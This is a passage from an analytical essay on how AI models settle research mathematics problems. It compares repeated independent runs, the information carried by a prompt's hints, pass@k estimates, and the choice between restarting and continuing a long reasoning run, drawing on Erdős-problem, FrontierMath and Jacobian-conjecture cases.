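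They then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets. Across all the attempts, it settled five of the 68.

| Erdős problem | Question | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if every finite part is very nearly two-colourable? | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the pairwise sums of n numbers? | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
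| 1 | How small can n whole numbers be if all their subsets have different sums? | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates can occur in a certain edge-counting problem? | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Lean accepted every proof, so these counts don't depend on a reader's judgement. But they are not quite success rates, because the budget and the agent's settings changed between attempts. No one steered any of the runs, so there is no session to compare them with.

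Results vary widely between problems. Astra solved problem 74 every time, although the most expensive success cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest. For problems 548 and 571, the table includes the one successful run, and both other attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore have a valid proof of each theorem but have never seen the model prove either one again. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra didn't settle, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, for a total of 172.

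Astra correctly disproved the conjecture in Problem 1 during the original benchmark run, but the benchmark score counts it as a failure because the run cost $405, which was over the limit. The overspend happened because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the software used estimates that were about half the actual prices.

As with the sum-product runs, runs that reached the same result did not always use the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three different arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. They warn that forming a proper opinion will take time.

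Success with one system may also not carry over to another. After a proof-search agent had settled Erdős problem 125, *h1* reported sixteen attempts on it with a different system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All sixteen ended because Lean ran out of time, so none produced a checked proof. This result doesn't show whether any of the attempts had found the right mathematics.

### Eleven runs on one hard problem

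People have run the same prompt many more times on questions with a definite answer, which are easy to mark. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports 20 runs of each of three models on 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 of the questions in no more than three of its 20 runs. Another run after one of those successes would probably have failed.

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven runs on a single problem to see how close the failures came, which a count of successes doesn't show. Naskręcki had contributed the problem to FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The problem asks for an exact large integer, and the official solution reaches it in seven steps. An unnamed frontier model attempted it under identical conditions each time, with at least roughly 100,000 reasoning tokens per run and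 no memory of earlier runs. One run got the right answer.

Naskręcki marked each step as found in full, in part or not at all. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, and some of its total scores don't match these marks, so the table below counts the marks.

| Step | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler underlying structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key invariant | 7 | 4 | 0 |
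| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive a set of auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Express the count through those objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

All eleven runs began with much the same algebra and experiments on small cases, and all made at least some progress on the first two steps. They diverged at the third step, and only the successful run found steps 3, 5 and 7 in full. Of the other ten, nine missed the last step entirely and one found part of it.

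Together, the ten failed runs contain steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 in full, but run 9, the best of them, had all four on its own. Pooling the runs would therefore have added at most fragments of the other three steps. A person working interactively, as Jang and Ryu did, might have spotted a promising fragment and asked the model to develop it, but independent runs cannot build on each other. Nobody tried an interactive session on this problem, so there is no matched comparison to show whether that would have worked.

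Agreement between runs didn't show that their answer was correct either. Three runs extrapolated from small cases, and their estimates were close to each other because they shared the same mistake, which made them 6.4, 6.5 and 6.8 percent too high. Two more runs answered zero because they treated one part of the answer vanishing as if it meant there was nothing to count.

In the successful run, the model submitted a program that it could not execute for the case in question within the session, and called the result "our best guess". The model expressed serious doubt in all eleven runs, so Naskręcki could not have identified the correct one by its confidence and needed the official answer.

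## How much of the answer does the clean prompt give away?

Someone who writes a prompt after a proof exists knows things that nobody knew when the search began. Lee's prompt for Nesterov's method ended with a suggestion about how to proceed, and Huang's prompts for the sum-product conjecture stated that it is false. If this kind of information is the main reason a single prompt succeeds, the long session was harder because the model had to discover what the prompt already contains.

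### From "it can be done" to the key lemma

Hints vary widely in strength. The table shows six kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest, with an example of each for the sum-product problem.

| Kind of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem is solvable | Someone recently settled this question |
| Which way the answer goes | The conjecture is false |
| The exact statement | It fails for real numbers, by a fixed amount in the exponent |
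| The field to draw on | Use algebraic number theory |
| The approach | Multiply units by other algebraic integers, in number fields of growing degree |
| The key lemma | Every unit except 1 and −1 has an entry whose size is below 0.62 or above 1.61 |

The lemma in the last row comes from the human disproof by Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*. They use it to show that different pairs of factors give different products. (GPT-5.5 Pro suggested it to them, as a replacement for a harder theorem.)

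The weaker hints are easy to overlook because they look like part of the question. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI ran in August 2025. The first version of a recent paper had proved a property of gradient descent for step sizes up to 1/L, where L limits how fast the slope can change. The second version raised this to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked whether it could improve the condition on the step size. The model reached 1.5/L with a correct proof. The request contained no method, but Bubeck knew that an improvement existed. The attached paper also contained a proof to build on and an example that ruled out anything above 1.75/L. OpenAI's internal models, which could run for a few hours, later reached 1.75/L from the question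 alone.

An exact statement can be a large hint too, since researchers often don't know what to prove. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) treats finding the statement as a separate task. The model is given the definitions and examples from a paper, with the theorem removed, and must write the single most natural conjecture.

### What a hint is worth

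We can use a simple model to estimate how much the stronger hints give away. Let q be the probability that a run without the hint picks the right approach, and s the probability that a run on the right approach ends in a correct proof. If no other approach works, runs without the hint succeed at a rate of qs. A prompt that names the approach raises the rate to s. The hint multiplies the success rate by 1/q, so we can say it is worth log₂(1/q) bits, with each bit doubling the rate.

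Suppose q is 1/200 and s is 1/2. Without the hint, one run in 400 succeeds, so a proof takes about 400 runs on average, compared with two when the hint is included. The hint supplies log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. Someone who tried the bare statement 100 times would have a 78 percent chance of seeing no proof, and might conclude that the model can't prove the theorem. Ten runs with the hint would almost certainly include a proof.

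A person can supply that much information with little steering. Each choice among five equally promising ideas supplies 2.3 bits, so three such choices in a session supply about 7 bits.

Gowers proposes a similar measure, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", in the remarks by Alon and colleagues on the unit distance problem. Under this measure, the difficulty of a proof is the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers suggests that the total work is something like 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs once the hint is known. For a 7.6-bit hint, 2^k is about 200, the same factor as before. The simple model multiplies the two terms instead of adding them, because a run on a wrong approach can take as much work as a run on the right one. Gowers acknowledges that the formula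 leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints.

The same hint can be worth different amounts to different solvers. For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint would be to look for a counterexample. It has only one alternative, so it takes one bit to write down. But Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, so he would count the hint as worth more than one bit. A mathematician who spent a sixteenth of their effort on disproofs would gain four bits from it. If we treat its effort the same way, OpenAI's model would have gained less than one bit. Arul Shankar read the model's working and found that a significant majority of it went into trying to build a counterexample.

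Someone who knows to look for a counterexample in algebraic number theory may still have most of the work left to do. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one using number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and he made no progress. Sawin explains that the step was hard to see because, with any one fixed field, the construction gives the same bound that Erdős got from the square grid, so there is no sign that a sequence of fields would do better.

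Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the nine who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's proof. That may be right, but choosing number theorists for the team would already have given away which field to look in.

*Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) applies a related logarithmic score to finished proofs. It scores each step by how hard it is to recover from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, based on how much of the step an automated prover can rebuild and how closely the step resembles what is already in the library. In a Claude proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an inequality that von Neumann proved in 1937 received the maximum score of 6.2 because it was not yet in Mathlib. The inequality that Anthropic's report singles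 out as the new idea scored 3.0. Bits of surprise therefore depend on what the solver already knows and can be a poor guide to how original a step is.

The simple model leaves out several other things:

- A run can change its approach. One of Huang's runs started in the wrong direction and still ended in a correct proof.
- Several approaches may work. Two of Huang's seven proofs didn't use units, and a prompt that recommended units might have prevented them.
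- A hint can change s as well as q. A model that knows an approach works may persist with it for longer, or it may handle the hint badly. *MathAdv* (2026) gave hints in ordinary language to two general-purpose models and two specialised Lean provers, and concluded that such hints can help the former but interfere with the latter.
- Runs without the hint reveal only the product qs. If they all fail, we can't tell whether the model never found the approach or found it and couldn't carry it out, unless someone reads the attempts.

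### Removing hints until the prompt stops working

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, came close to measuring a hint by taking it away. Their theorem is about a simple way to learn from n labelled examples. Split the examples into three equal blocks, choose a rule that makes no mistakes on each block, and classify new cases by majority vote. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the vote is at most a constant times

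(d + log(1/δ)) / n,

where d measures how flexible the allowed rules are. Apart from the constant, no method can do better.

On 8 June 2026, they gave GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the problem statement alone. Neither produced a complete proof. Rawal had already found a proof, so they wrote a new prompt with a short list of hints from it. They kept removing hints, checking each time whether some runs of GPT-5.5 Pro could still recover the main steps. The final prompt contained three key hints.

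The first hint was to look at overlaps. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three rules are wrong, so it is enough to bound the moments of the size of the overlap between two error sets. The second hint was an identity for these moments. Given r randomly chosen test points, let p be the probability that a rule trained on a random block is wrong at all of them. Two rules trained on separate blocks fail independently, so they are both wrong at all r points with probability p². The r-th moment of the overlap is the average of p² over all choices of the points. The third hint was to build up p one point at a time, by studying the probability that a rule is wrong at the next point given that it was wrong at all the earlier ones.

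The model still had to show that these conditional probabilities are rarely large and then find a quantity that shrinks by a fixed factor each time a point is added. Both steps take real work, but the prompt contained the approach and the central identity, so the prompt sits near the bottom of the table of hints.

In their tests, the final prompt "sometimes" produced versions of the main recursive construction. This can't be converted into bits, because they give no counts for either prompt and they required less in the second test. The runs from the bare statement had to produce a complete proof, while the later runs had to produce only the main construction. There was also no long session to compare with, because the original proof was Rawal's.

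A prompt can give away most of a known proof and still leave room for the model to improve on it. Rawal's proof sorted the conditional probabilities into ranges by powers of two, then added up the contributions from every combination of ranges. One of the hinted runs led to a single recursion that replaced all of this, and the published proof uses that recursion.

### A warm-up problem about black holes

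Hints don't have to look like hints. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist, describes in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues how he tested GPT-5 Pro on a result of his own that it had not seen. The question was about an equation for static waves around a rotating black hole:

∂_r(Δ ∂_r ψ) + ∂_x((1 − x²) ∂_x ψ) = 0, with Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

Here r is a distance coordinate, x is the cosine of the angle from the axis, and M and a describe the mass and spin. Lupsasca wanted to find the equation's symmetries, the transformations that turn solutions into other solutions.

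GPT-5 Pro thought for 5 minutes and 13 seconds and wrongly answered that the equation had no symmetries beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca then opened a new chat and asked about the same equation in empty space, where M and a are zero. After 10 minutes and 27 seconds, the model correctly gave all the symmetries. Lupsasca asked the original question again in the same words, and after another 18 minutes and 9 seconds the model gave the right answer for the black hole.

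Lupsasca concludes that "scaffolding mattered" and suggests that the easier problem primed the model. It probably did, but the easier problem is also much closer to the hard one than it looks. Define two new coordinates:

ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)), z = (r − M)x.

In these coordinates, the black hole equation becomes exactly the empty-space equation, so a change of variables turns each symmetry from the warm-up into a symmetry of the original problem. For example, sliding everything along the z axis is a symmetry in empty space, and rewriting it in terms of r and x gives the first of the black hole symmetries. Lupsasca mentions a coordinate change as one way the model might have found its answer.

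When the model was given the original question again, its context already contained a solution that only needed translating. Lupsasca knew from his own work that the black hole equation had such symmetries. But trying the case without a black hole first is natural for a physicist, and someone who didn't know the answer could have suggested it.

We can't say how much the warm-up helped from one run of each kind. If GPT-5 Pro answered the cold question correctly half the time, a failure followed by a success wouldn't be surprising. The successful answer also took more than three times as long as the failed one.

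OpenAI's later account, *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026), leaves out the failed attempt and the warm-up. According to the article, Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro the equation "with minimal guidance" and it returned the symmetries after about 18 minutes. Including the warm-up, the model's thinking in the successful chat took almost 29 minutes. The only one-shot attempt at the black hole equation that Lupsasca describes failed, but a reader of the article would think the model had succeeded in one shot.

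### Handing over a related proof

The published transcript in which GPT-5.5 Pro disproves the sum-product conjecture contains a much more obvious hint. Bubeck posted the transcript, and Boris Alexeev wrote the prompts. Huang points out that one prompt contained the whole unit distance proof and an instruction to use the same approach. This gave the model the field and most of the approach, so Huang is right to call it a substantial hint and not to count the result as an autonomous disproof.

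The hint may have raised this model's success rate very little, though, even if it contains most of the argument, because the model usually found the argument anyway. Without the unit distance proof, Huang's script succeeded in seven of eight runs. A success rate can't exceed 1, so adding the proof could have raised this one by a factor of at most 8/7, or about 0.2 bits. Even if the script's true success rate without the proof was only one half, the proof could have added at most one bit.

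The same proof was far more useful to Bloom and colleagues, who returned to the conjecture because of it. Erdős published the conjecture in 1976, and nobody had disproved it in the fifty years since.

Bloom and colleagues also needed a construction from Balog and Wooley, who had studied sets made by multiplying a short geometric progression by a run of consecutive numbers. These sets have fewer sums and products than expected, but the saving is only logarithmic, because the terms of a geometric progression quickly become far apart. Bloom and colleagues replaced the progression with units in a field of high degree, which are packed much more densely, and the run of numbers with a box of algebraic integers. The unit distance proof led them to these fields, but they still had to work out which set to build there.

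### Spoiler-free guidance to the Jacobian counterexample

In the cases so far, people chose the hints. But hints can also accumulate in a prompt when its writer is trying to keep them out, as happened in an attempt to reconstruct the discovery of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps whose coordinates are given by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also made of polynomials. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, the conjecture had been open since 1939 when Alpöge gave a counterexample in three dimensions on 19 July 2026. He had used Claude Fable 5, but van den Essen (2026) writes in *An elementary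 way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that it was "not at all clear" how he had found it. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then showed how someone could find a counterexample with elementary mathematics.

Blind search was very unlikely to work. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports a calculation by Tao for maps of degree seven. Such a map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each with 120 coefficients, so there are 360 numbers to choose. The determinant can have degree up to 18, which gives it 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. Any hint about the form of the map could save a huge amount of searching.

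*How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* describes an attempt by Hacker News user SonOfLilit to see the reasoning that leads to the counterexample. SonOfLilit gave the counterexample to one copy of Claude Fable and asked it to write guidance without spoilers. A second copy, starting from an empty context, tried to follow the guidance. If the second copy succeeded, the first removed details from the guidance. If it failed, SonOfLilit quoted its status report to the first copy and asked it to change the prompt to prevent the same mistake.

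In SonOfLilit's summary, the first of the remaining ideas is to avoid certain standard ways of simplifying the problem, because they make this counterexample more complicated. The others are to work in three dimensions rather than two, to look for a map that sends three points rather than two to the same place, and to build that map by composing two simpler maps whose determinants are x and c/x, where c is a constant.

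The last of these gives away a great deal. When you compose two maps, their determinants multiply, so determinants of x and c/x give the constant c. Someone who starts from this idea doesn't need 1,329 coefficients to vanish by coincidence, because the cancellation is built in. The main difficulty left is at x = 0, where c/x is undefined, and SonOfLilit's summary includes a way to handle this.

Each time the second copy went wrong, a model that knew the answer corrected the prompt. Each correction added the information from the answer that the last run had lacked. After enough rounds, the prompt can contain everything a knowledgeable person would have said during an interactive session, even though nobody replies during the final run.

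SonOfLilit links to one successful run, gives no success rate, and doubts that the four ideas alone would work consistently without a good scaffold. A longer prompt, also published, contains "everything needed". There are no reported runs from the bare statement for comparison, and Alpöge's own exchanges with Claude are not public. The reconstruction shows that Fable can reach the counterexample with detailed guidance, but not how much guidance Alpöge gave.

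### Reruns that start from the statement

Information in the prompt can't explain every clean success, because some reruns had very little of it. Huang's prompts gave only the first three hints in the table. They didn't mention number fields, units or the unit distance problem, so the model had to find the other three itself.

The hint about direction is also easy to replace, since trying both directions only doubles the compute needed. This answers Gowers's worry that a one-bit hint can be worth more than one bit. The hint is worth more to people who would otherwise spend nearly all their time on the wrong direction, but a script can divide its runs equally between proving and disproving the conjecture, however strongly everyone believes it.

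*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and told models to "prove or refute" each one, with no hint about which to do. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each conjecture once, with the full paper and web search, and produced 49 candidate counterexamples and 33 candidate proofs at a median cost of about a dollar per conjecture. Two stronger models then tried the unresolved ones, with the earlier failed attempts in their context, and raised the totals to 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. In a separate review by the same models, 84 percent of the candidates held up, but no experts checked them.

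This suggests that models often choose a side without help. But some of the counterexamples were trivial, such as a graph with a single point, and seem to depend on careless wording rather than refute the intended conjecture. Huang's prompt avoided this problem because it stated a precise theorem that mathematicians had already proved. Anyone working on an open problem has to get the statement right first. The sum-product conjecture had versions for whole numbers, real numbers and complex numbers, and Bloom and colleagues note that the whole-number version may still be true. A person who didn't know this might have used the entire budget trying to disprove the wrong version.

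Knowing that a problem is solvable is harder to replace than knowing whether to prove or disprove it, because one can make up for not knowing the direction by trying both. Without knowing which problems are solvable, one has to attempt many that the model can't solve. In the Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra settled five of 68 conjectures, so someone choosing at random would have tried about 14 for each one it could settle. Being told that a particular conjecture was among the five would have been worth nearly four bits of information.

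## Was the long session just unlucky?

A fresh run can succeed where the model struggled in a long session, even if the new prompt reveals nothing about the proof, because the model's earlier attempts may have been repeatedly unlucky. How plausible this is depends on how often the model succeeds and whether a run that starts badly can recover.

### Independent attempts

Suppose that runs don't affect each other and that each produces a correct proof with probability p. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one proof is

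1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the first proof takes 1/p runs on average. With p = 0.1 the average is ten runs, but searches vary a lot around it. One in ten succeeds at the first attempt, just over half succeed within seven, and about 4 percent need more than 30, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.042. Earlier failures don't change the odds, so someone who has failed 30 times has the same 10 percent chance on the next run as someone who is just starting.

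Whether luck could explain the Nesterov case depends on the model's success rate. Ryu tried nearly a dozen approaches before one worked, and the single prompt succeeded on its third try. If we loosely treat the session as eleven failed runs, a model that succeeds a third of the time would fail all eleven times in only 1.2 percent of sessions. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time would do so in 31 percent of sessions, and would still have a 27 percent chance of success within three tries of the prompt.

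To estimate pass@k from data, one could put the observed success rate into the formula above. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives too low an answer on average. It uses a different estimate for n runs of which c are correct:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, one of Naskręcki's eleven runs succeeded. Five runs picked at random from the eleven include that one with probability 5/11, so the estimate of pass@5 is 45 percent. Putting 1/11 into the simple formula gives 38 percent.

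If the true success rate is one half, the true pass@2 is 75 percent. Two runs then give zero, one or two successes with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. For these outcomes the simple formula gives 0, 75 and 100 percent, and its weighted average of 62.5 percent is too low. The other estimate gives 0, 100 and 100 percent, which average to the correct 75 percent.

That estimate also assumes independent runs. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes a method that generates its attempts together so that they differ, and acknowledges that this slightly biases the estimate. In an interactive session, the attempts depend on each other much more, because the person uses each failure to decide what to try next.

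### What a handful of runs can establish

An estimate that is right on average can still be unreliable in a single case. Huang had seven successes in eight runs, so every pair of those runs contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@2 is exactly 100 percent, which isn't credible. An interval for the success rate is more informative. The exact 95 percent interval excludes a rate only if that rate would give seven or more successes in eight runs, or seven or fewer, less than 2.5 percent of the time.

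| Result | Exact 95 percent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| One success in one run | 2.5% to 100% |
| First success on the third run (the Nesterov prompt) | 0.8% to 84% |
| One success in eleven runs (Naskręcki) | 0.2% to 41% |
| Seven successes in eight runs (Huang) | 47% to 99.7% |

One successful run is therefore good evidence against a success rate of one in a thousand, but it can't distinguish a prompt that works one time in twenty from one that always works.

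The interval taught in introductory statistics, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable for counts this small. After one success in one run it has zero width, at 100 percent, and for Huang's runs it goes from 65 to 110 percent. *Don't Pass@𝑘*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, recommends a Bayesian interval instead, which starts from an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the runs. If every rate was equally likely, one success in one run gives an interval from 16 to 99 percent. Treating all rates as equally likely is reasonable for the school competition problems tested in the paper. It is generous for a theorem that specialists had failed to prove for decades, because it assumes, before any attempt, a 50 percent chance that the success rate is above one half.

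### Which attempts become stories

Readers rarely see a random sample of attempts, because people publicise the sessions that ended in a proof and the one-shot reproductions that were striking.

If 1,000 teams each work on a theorem that their model proves in 10 percent of runs, about 42 of them will fail 30 times in a row. If those 42 teams then each write a new prompt that doesn't change the odds, about four will get a proof on the first attempt. The other 38 will have nothing to announce, and someone who reads only about the four successes will conclude that a good prompt can replace weeks of work.

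Selection also affects the length of the session. If Ryu's first request had produced a proof, there would have been no twelve-hour session to compare with a single prompt. Sessions become long partly because their early runs failed, so a fresh run will do better than those early runs on average, just as a student who does unusually badly on one exam usually does better on the next.

It also matters whether people report how many times they ran a prompt. Someone who runs a prompt twenty times at a 10 percent success rate has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one proof, and the transcript of that run will look the same as one from a prompt that always works. Jang and Ryu avoided this problem by reporting that they needed three tries, and Huang by publishing the failed run.

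### When a bad start ruins a run

We have assumed so far that an extra hour on an old run is as useful as an hour on a new one. That would be wrong if a run can get permanently stuck on a bad approach. Suppose that 30 percent of runs finish in one hour and the rest never finish. Restarting every hour until a run finishes takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3 hours, on average. Without restarts, the average wait is infinite, because there is a 70 percent chance that the run never finishes.

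Continuing can also be the better choice. In each row of the next table, a new run has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in its first hour, but the rows differ in what happens after that.

| How a run behaves | One run of two hours | Two new runs of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour brings the same 10 percent chance | 19% | 19% |
| A run that fails in the first hour is stuck | 10% | 19% |
| Each hour brings a 20 percent chance of finding the right approach; half of such runs finish within that hour, the rest in the next | 28% | 19% |

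Success rates from one-hour runs are the same in all three rows, so they can't show whether a long session was a bad use of time. That depends on how the chance of finishing in the next hour changes as a run continues. If that chance falls below a new run's, restarting is better.

In 1993, the computer scientists Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed that if one knows how a program's running time varies, the best policy is to stop every run after the same fixed time and start again. If one doesn't know, they recommend runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in which every second run of a given length is followed by a run twice as long. On average, this takes longer than the best policy by at most roughly a logarithmic factor. In the example where 30 percent of runs finish in an hour, it takes about 4.1 hours on average, compared with 3.3 for restarting every hour.

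The gains can be enormous. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied programs that fill in a puzzle one choice at a time and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. In one experiment, they ran the same program 10,000 times on one partly completed Latin square, a grid in which every symbol must appear once in each row and column. They changed only how the program broke ties between equally good choices. Half the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5 percent had not finished after 100,000. The average kept changing as they added runs, because occasionally a new run was long enough to shift it.

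Running times like these have a heavy tail, which means that the chance of a run lasting longer than x falls only like a power of x:

P(X > x) ≈ C x^(−α).

If α is below 1, the formula gives an infinite average. It can't hold for arbitrarily long runs, because these programs would eventually finish, but it fitted over the range that Gomes and colleagues measured. By contrast, when the chance of success is the same every hour, the probability of waiting longer than a given time falls exponentially with that time.

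On a harder grid, about 70 percent of runs had failed after 300 backtracks. With a restart after every fourth backtrack, the failure rate for the same total was about 0.01 percent. The right cutoff depends on the problem, though. These are their results for a problem about moving packages between cities by truck and plane:

| Backtracks allowed per run | Runs that succeed | Average total backtracks to a solution |
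|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

A run with 128,000 backtracks is about 35 times as likely to succeed as a run with 16, but finding a solution with the longer runs takes 165 times as much work. Very short runs are nearly as wasteful, since they hardly ever get far enough. Restarts helped very little on another problem, about stacking blocks, because its running times didn't have a heavy tail.

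This theory assumes that one can tell immediately when a run has succeeded. If an expert has to read the output of every restart, many short runs may save computation but take up a lot of the expert's time.

### Do language models get stuck?

Language models have trouble recovering from early mistakes. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to competition problems, removed the final answers, and gave the rest to a model as the start of its own reasoning. In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. This change lowered one small model's accuracy from 94.8 to 28.5 percent and another's from 71.4 to 37.0, even though the rest of the argument was the same and the models had plenty of room to redo the calculation.

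Mistakes that models make on their own have similar effects. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) judged that 89 percent of 484 wrong solutions from four models contained a wrong commitment that the model never revised. For a model with 20 billion parameters, restarting just before the mistake led to a correct answer in 17.5 percent of the runs, compared with 6.7 percent when restarting from a later point, typically where the model was already checking its work. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that continuing from even the first fifth of a wrong solution was usually much less likely to succeed than starting from nothing. When they trained models to abandon a poor start, the share of responses in which the models did so rose from 0.5 percent to over 30 percent, and their accuracy improved.

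These experiments begin with runs already known to have failed, but someone in the middle of a session doesn't know whether the run will fail. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision as it would arise in practice, using records of 147,002 attempts by coding agents to fix software problems. After 20,000 tokens, none of the predictors tested distinguished successful from failing attempts at the same task better than chance. Under the same total token limit, continuing did better than restarting in 216 of 224 settings. In one setting, with a 75,000-token limit, continuing solved 28.7 percent of tasks, while restarting the least promising half of the runs solved 20.7 percent. A restart used up 20,000 tokens and was as likely to replace a good run as a bad one.

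Most of the variation in that data was between tasks. On a scale where 1 means all attempts at a task have the same outcome, the four collections of runs scored from 0.71 to 0.82, so for most of these software problems a second attempt would have ended like the first. Hard theorems may be different, since GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts had mixed results on three of the five Erdős problems it settled.

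*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) also found that continuing beat restarting in mathematics, in all nine comparisons with exactly matched token budgets. But these came from cases where the partial solution already led to a correct answer most of the time, so the sample over-represented good starts, just as the earlier experiments over-represented bad ones. With a larger budget, new runs reached the same success threshold in 11 of 13 such cases. For the two small models tested, a good start mostly saved time and rarely led to an answer that new runs couldn't reach.

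Whether restarting is better than resuming also depends on when the failure happens. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after an early failure, agents completed 58 of 60 goals when they restarted and 47 of 60 when they resumed. After late failures, resuming used 24 percent less energy per completed goal than restarting, because restarting threw away so much finished work.

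A restart can keep useful work from the earlier run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding runs that looked likely to fail and began new ones with an empty conversation. This alone raised the share of solved problems from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. When the new run could also inspect the code changes from the old one, and use or ignore them, the share rose to 71.8 percent. Ryu did something similar by hand when he moved trusted results into new chats. A prompt written after a session can also leave out the wrong turns and keep the useful parts, but those parts give the model a hint.

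### Telling luck from hints

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, come closest to separating the two for proofs. They gave four models 57 olympiad problems, in some runs alone and in others with a solution sketch of at most 25 words. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 produced a proof within 200,000 output tokens in 162 of 171 runs. So when it fails without the sketch, it usually lacks the approach rather than the ability to carry it out.

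They also used the success rates of short runs to predict how many problems long runs would solve. For GPT-5.5, the formula for independent attempts was typically off by only 2.4 runs out of 171, so continuing an unfinished run worked about as well as starting a new one. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was off by 7.2. Allowing for the extra time Opus needed to turn an approach into a proof cut the error to 2.9. Opus is therefore closer to the last row of the table of one- and two-hour runs, where stopping early wastes a good idea. Neither result fits a model that usually gets stuck for good, although each long run included repeated rounds of self-criticism, which may have helped the models get unstuck.

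A lucky run and a hint both supply a model like GPT-5.5 with the missing approach. To find out which one did so in a particular case, one can run the bare question again from an empty context, with the same model and budget. The bare question should succeed about as often as the prepared prompt if the session was merely unlucky, and should keep failing if the prompt's information made the difference.

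As with Lupsasca's black hole question, one run of each prompt can't settle this. Four runs of each are enough if one prompt succeeds every time and the other never does. If the two prompts were equally good and four of the eight runs succeeded, all four successes would belong to the same prompt only 2 times in 70. Smaller differences take more runs to detect, and reliably telling a 10 percent success rate from a 30 percent one takes about sixty runs of each prompt.

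Reading the failed runs also helps, because a hint about the approach adds little if several of them had already found it. Anyone who has kept the full session can also start new runs from different points in it. If the success rate drops sharply after one message, that would show the session got stuck there, while a steady rate would point to bad luck. Nobody outside OpenAI can now do this for the Nesterov session, because the company has withdrawn GPT-5 Pro.

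## Can a prompt make a model work harder?

A new prompt can also make a proof more likely without giving a hint, if it gets the model to search for longer. Although the user sees only one request and one reply, the model can try and abandon many approaches in its reasoning tokens, or divide them among agents, which are copies of the model working in parallel. A single prompt can therefore start a longer search than an evening of conversation. OpenAI's unit distance proof, for instance, came from one request to a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

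### A two-page proof from 64 agents

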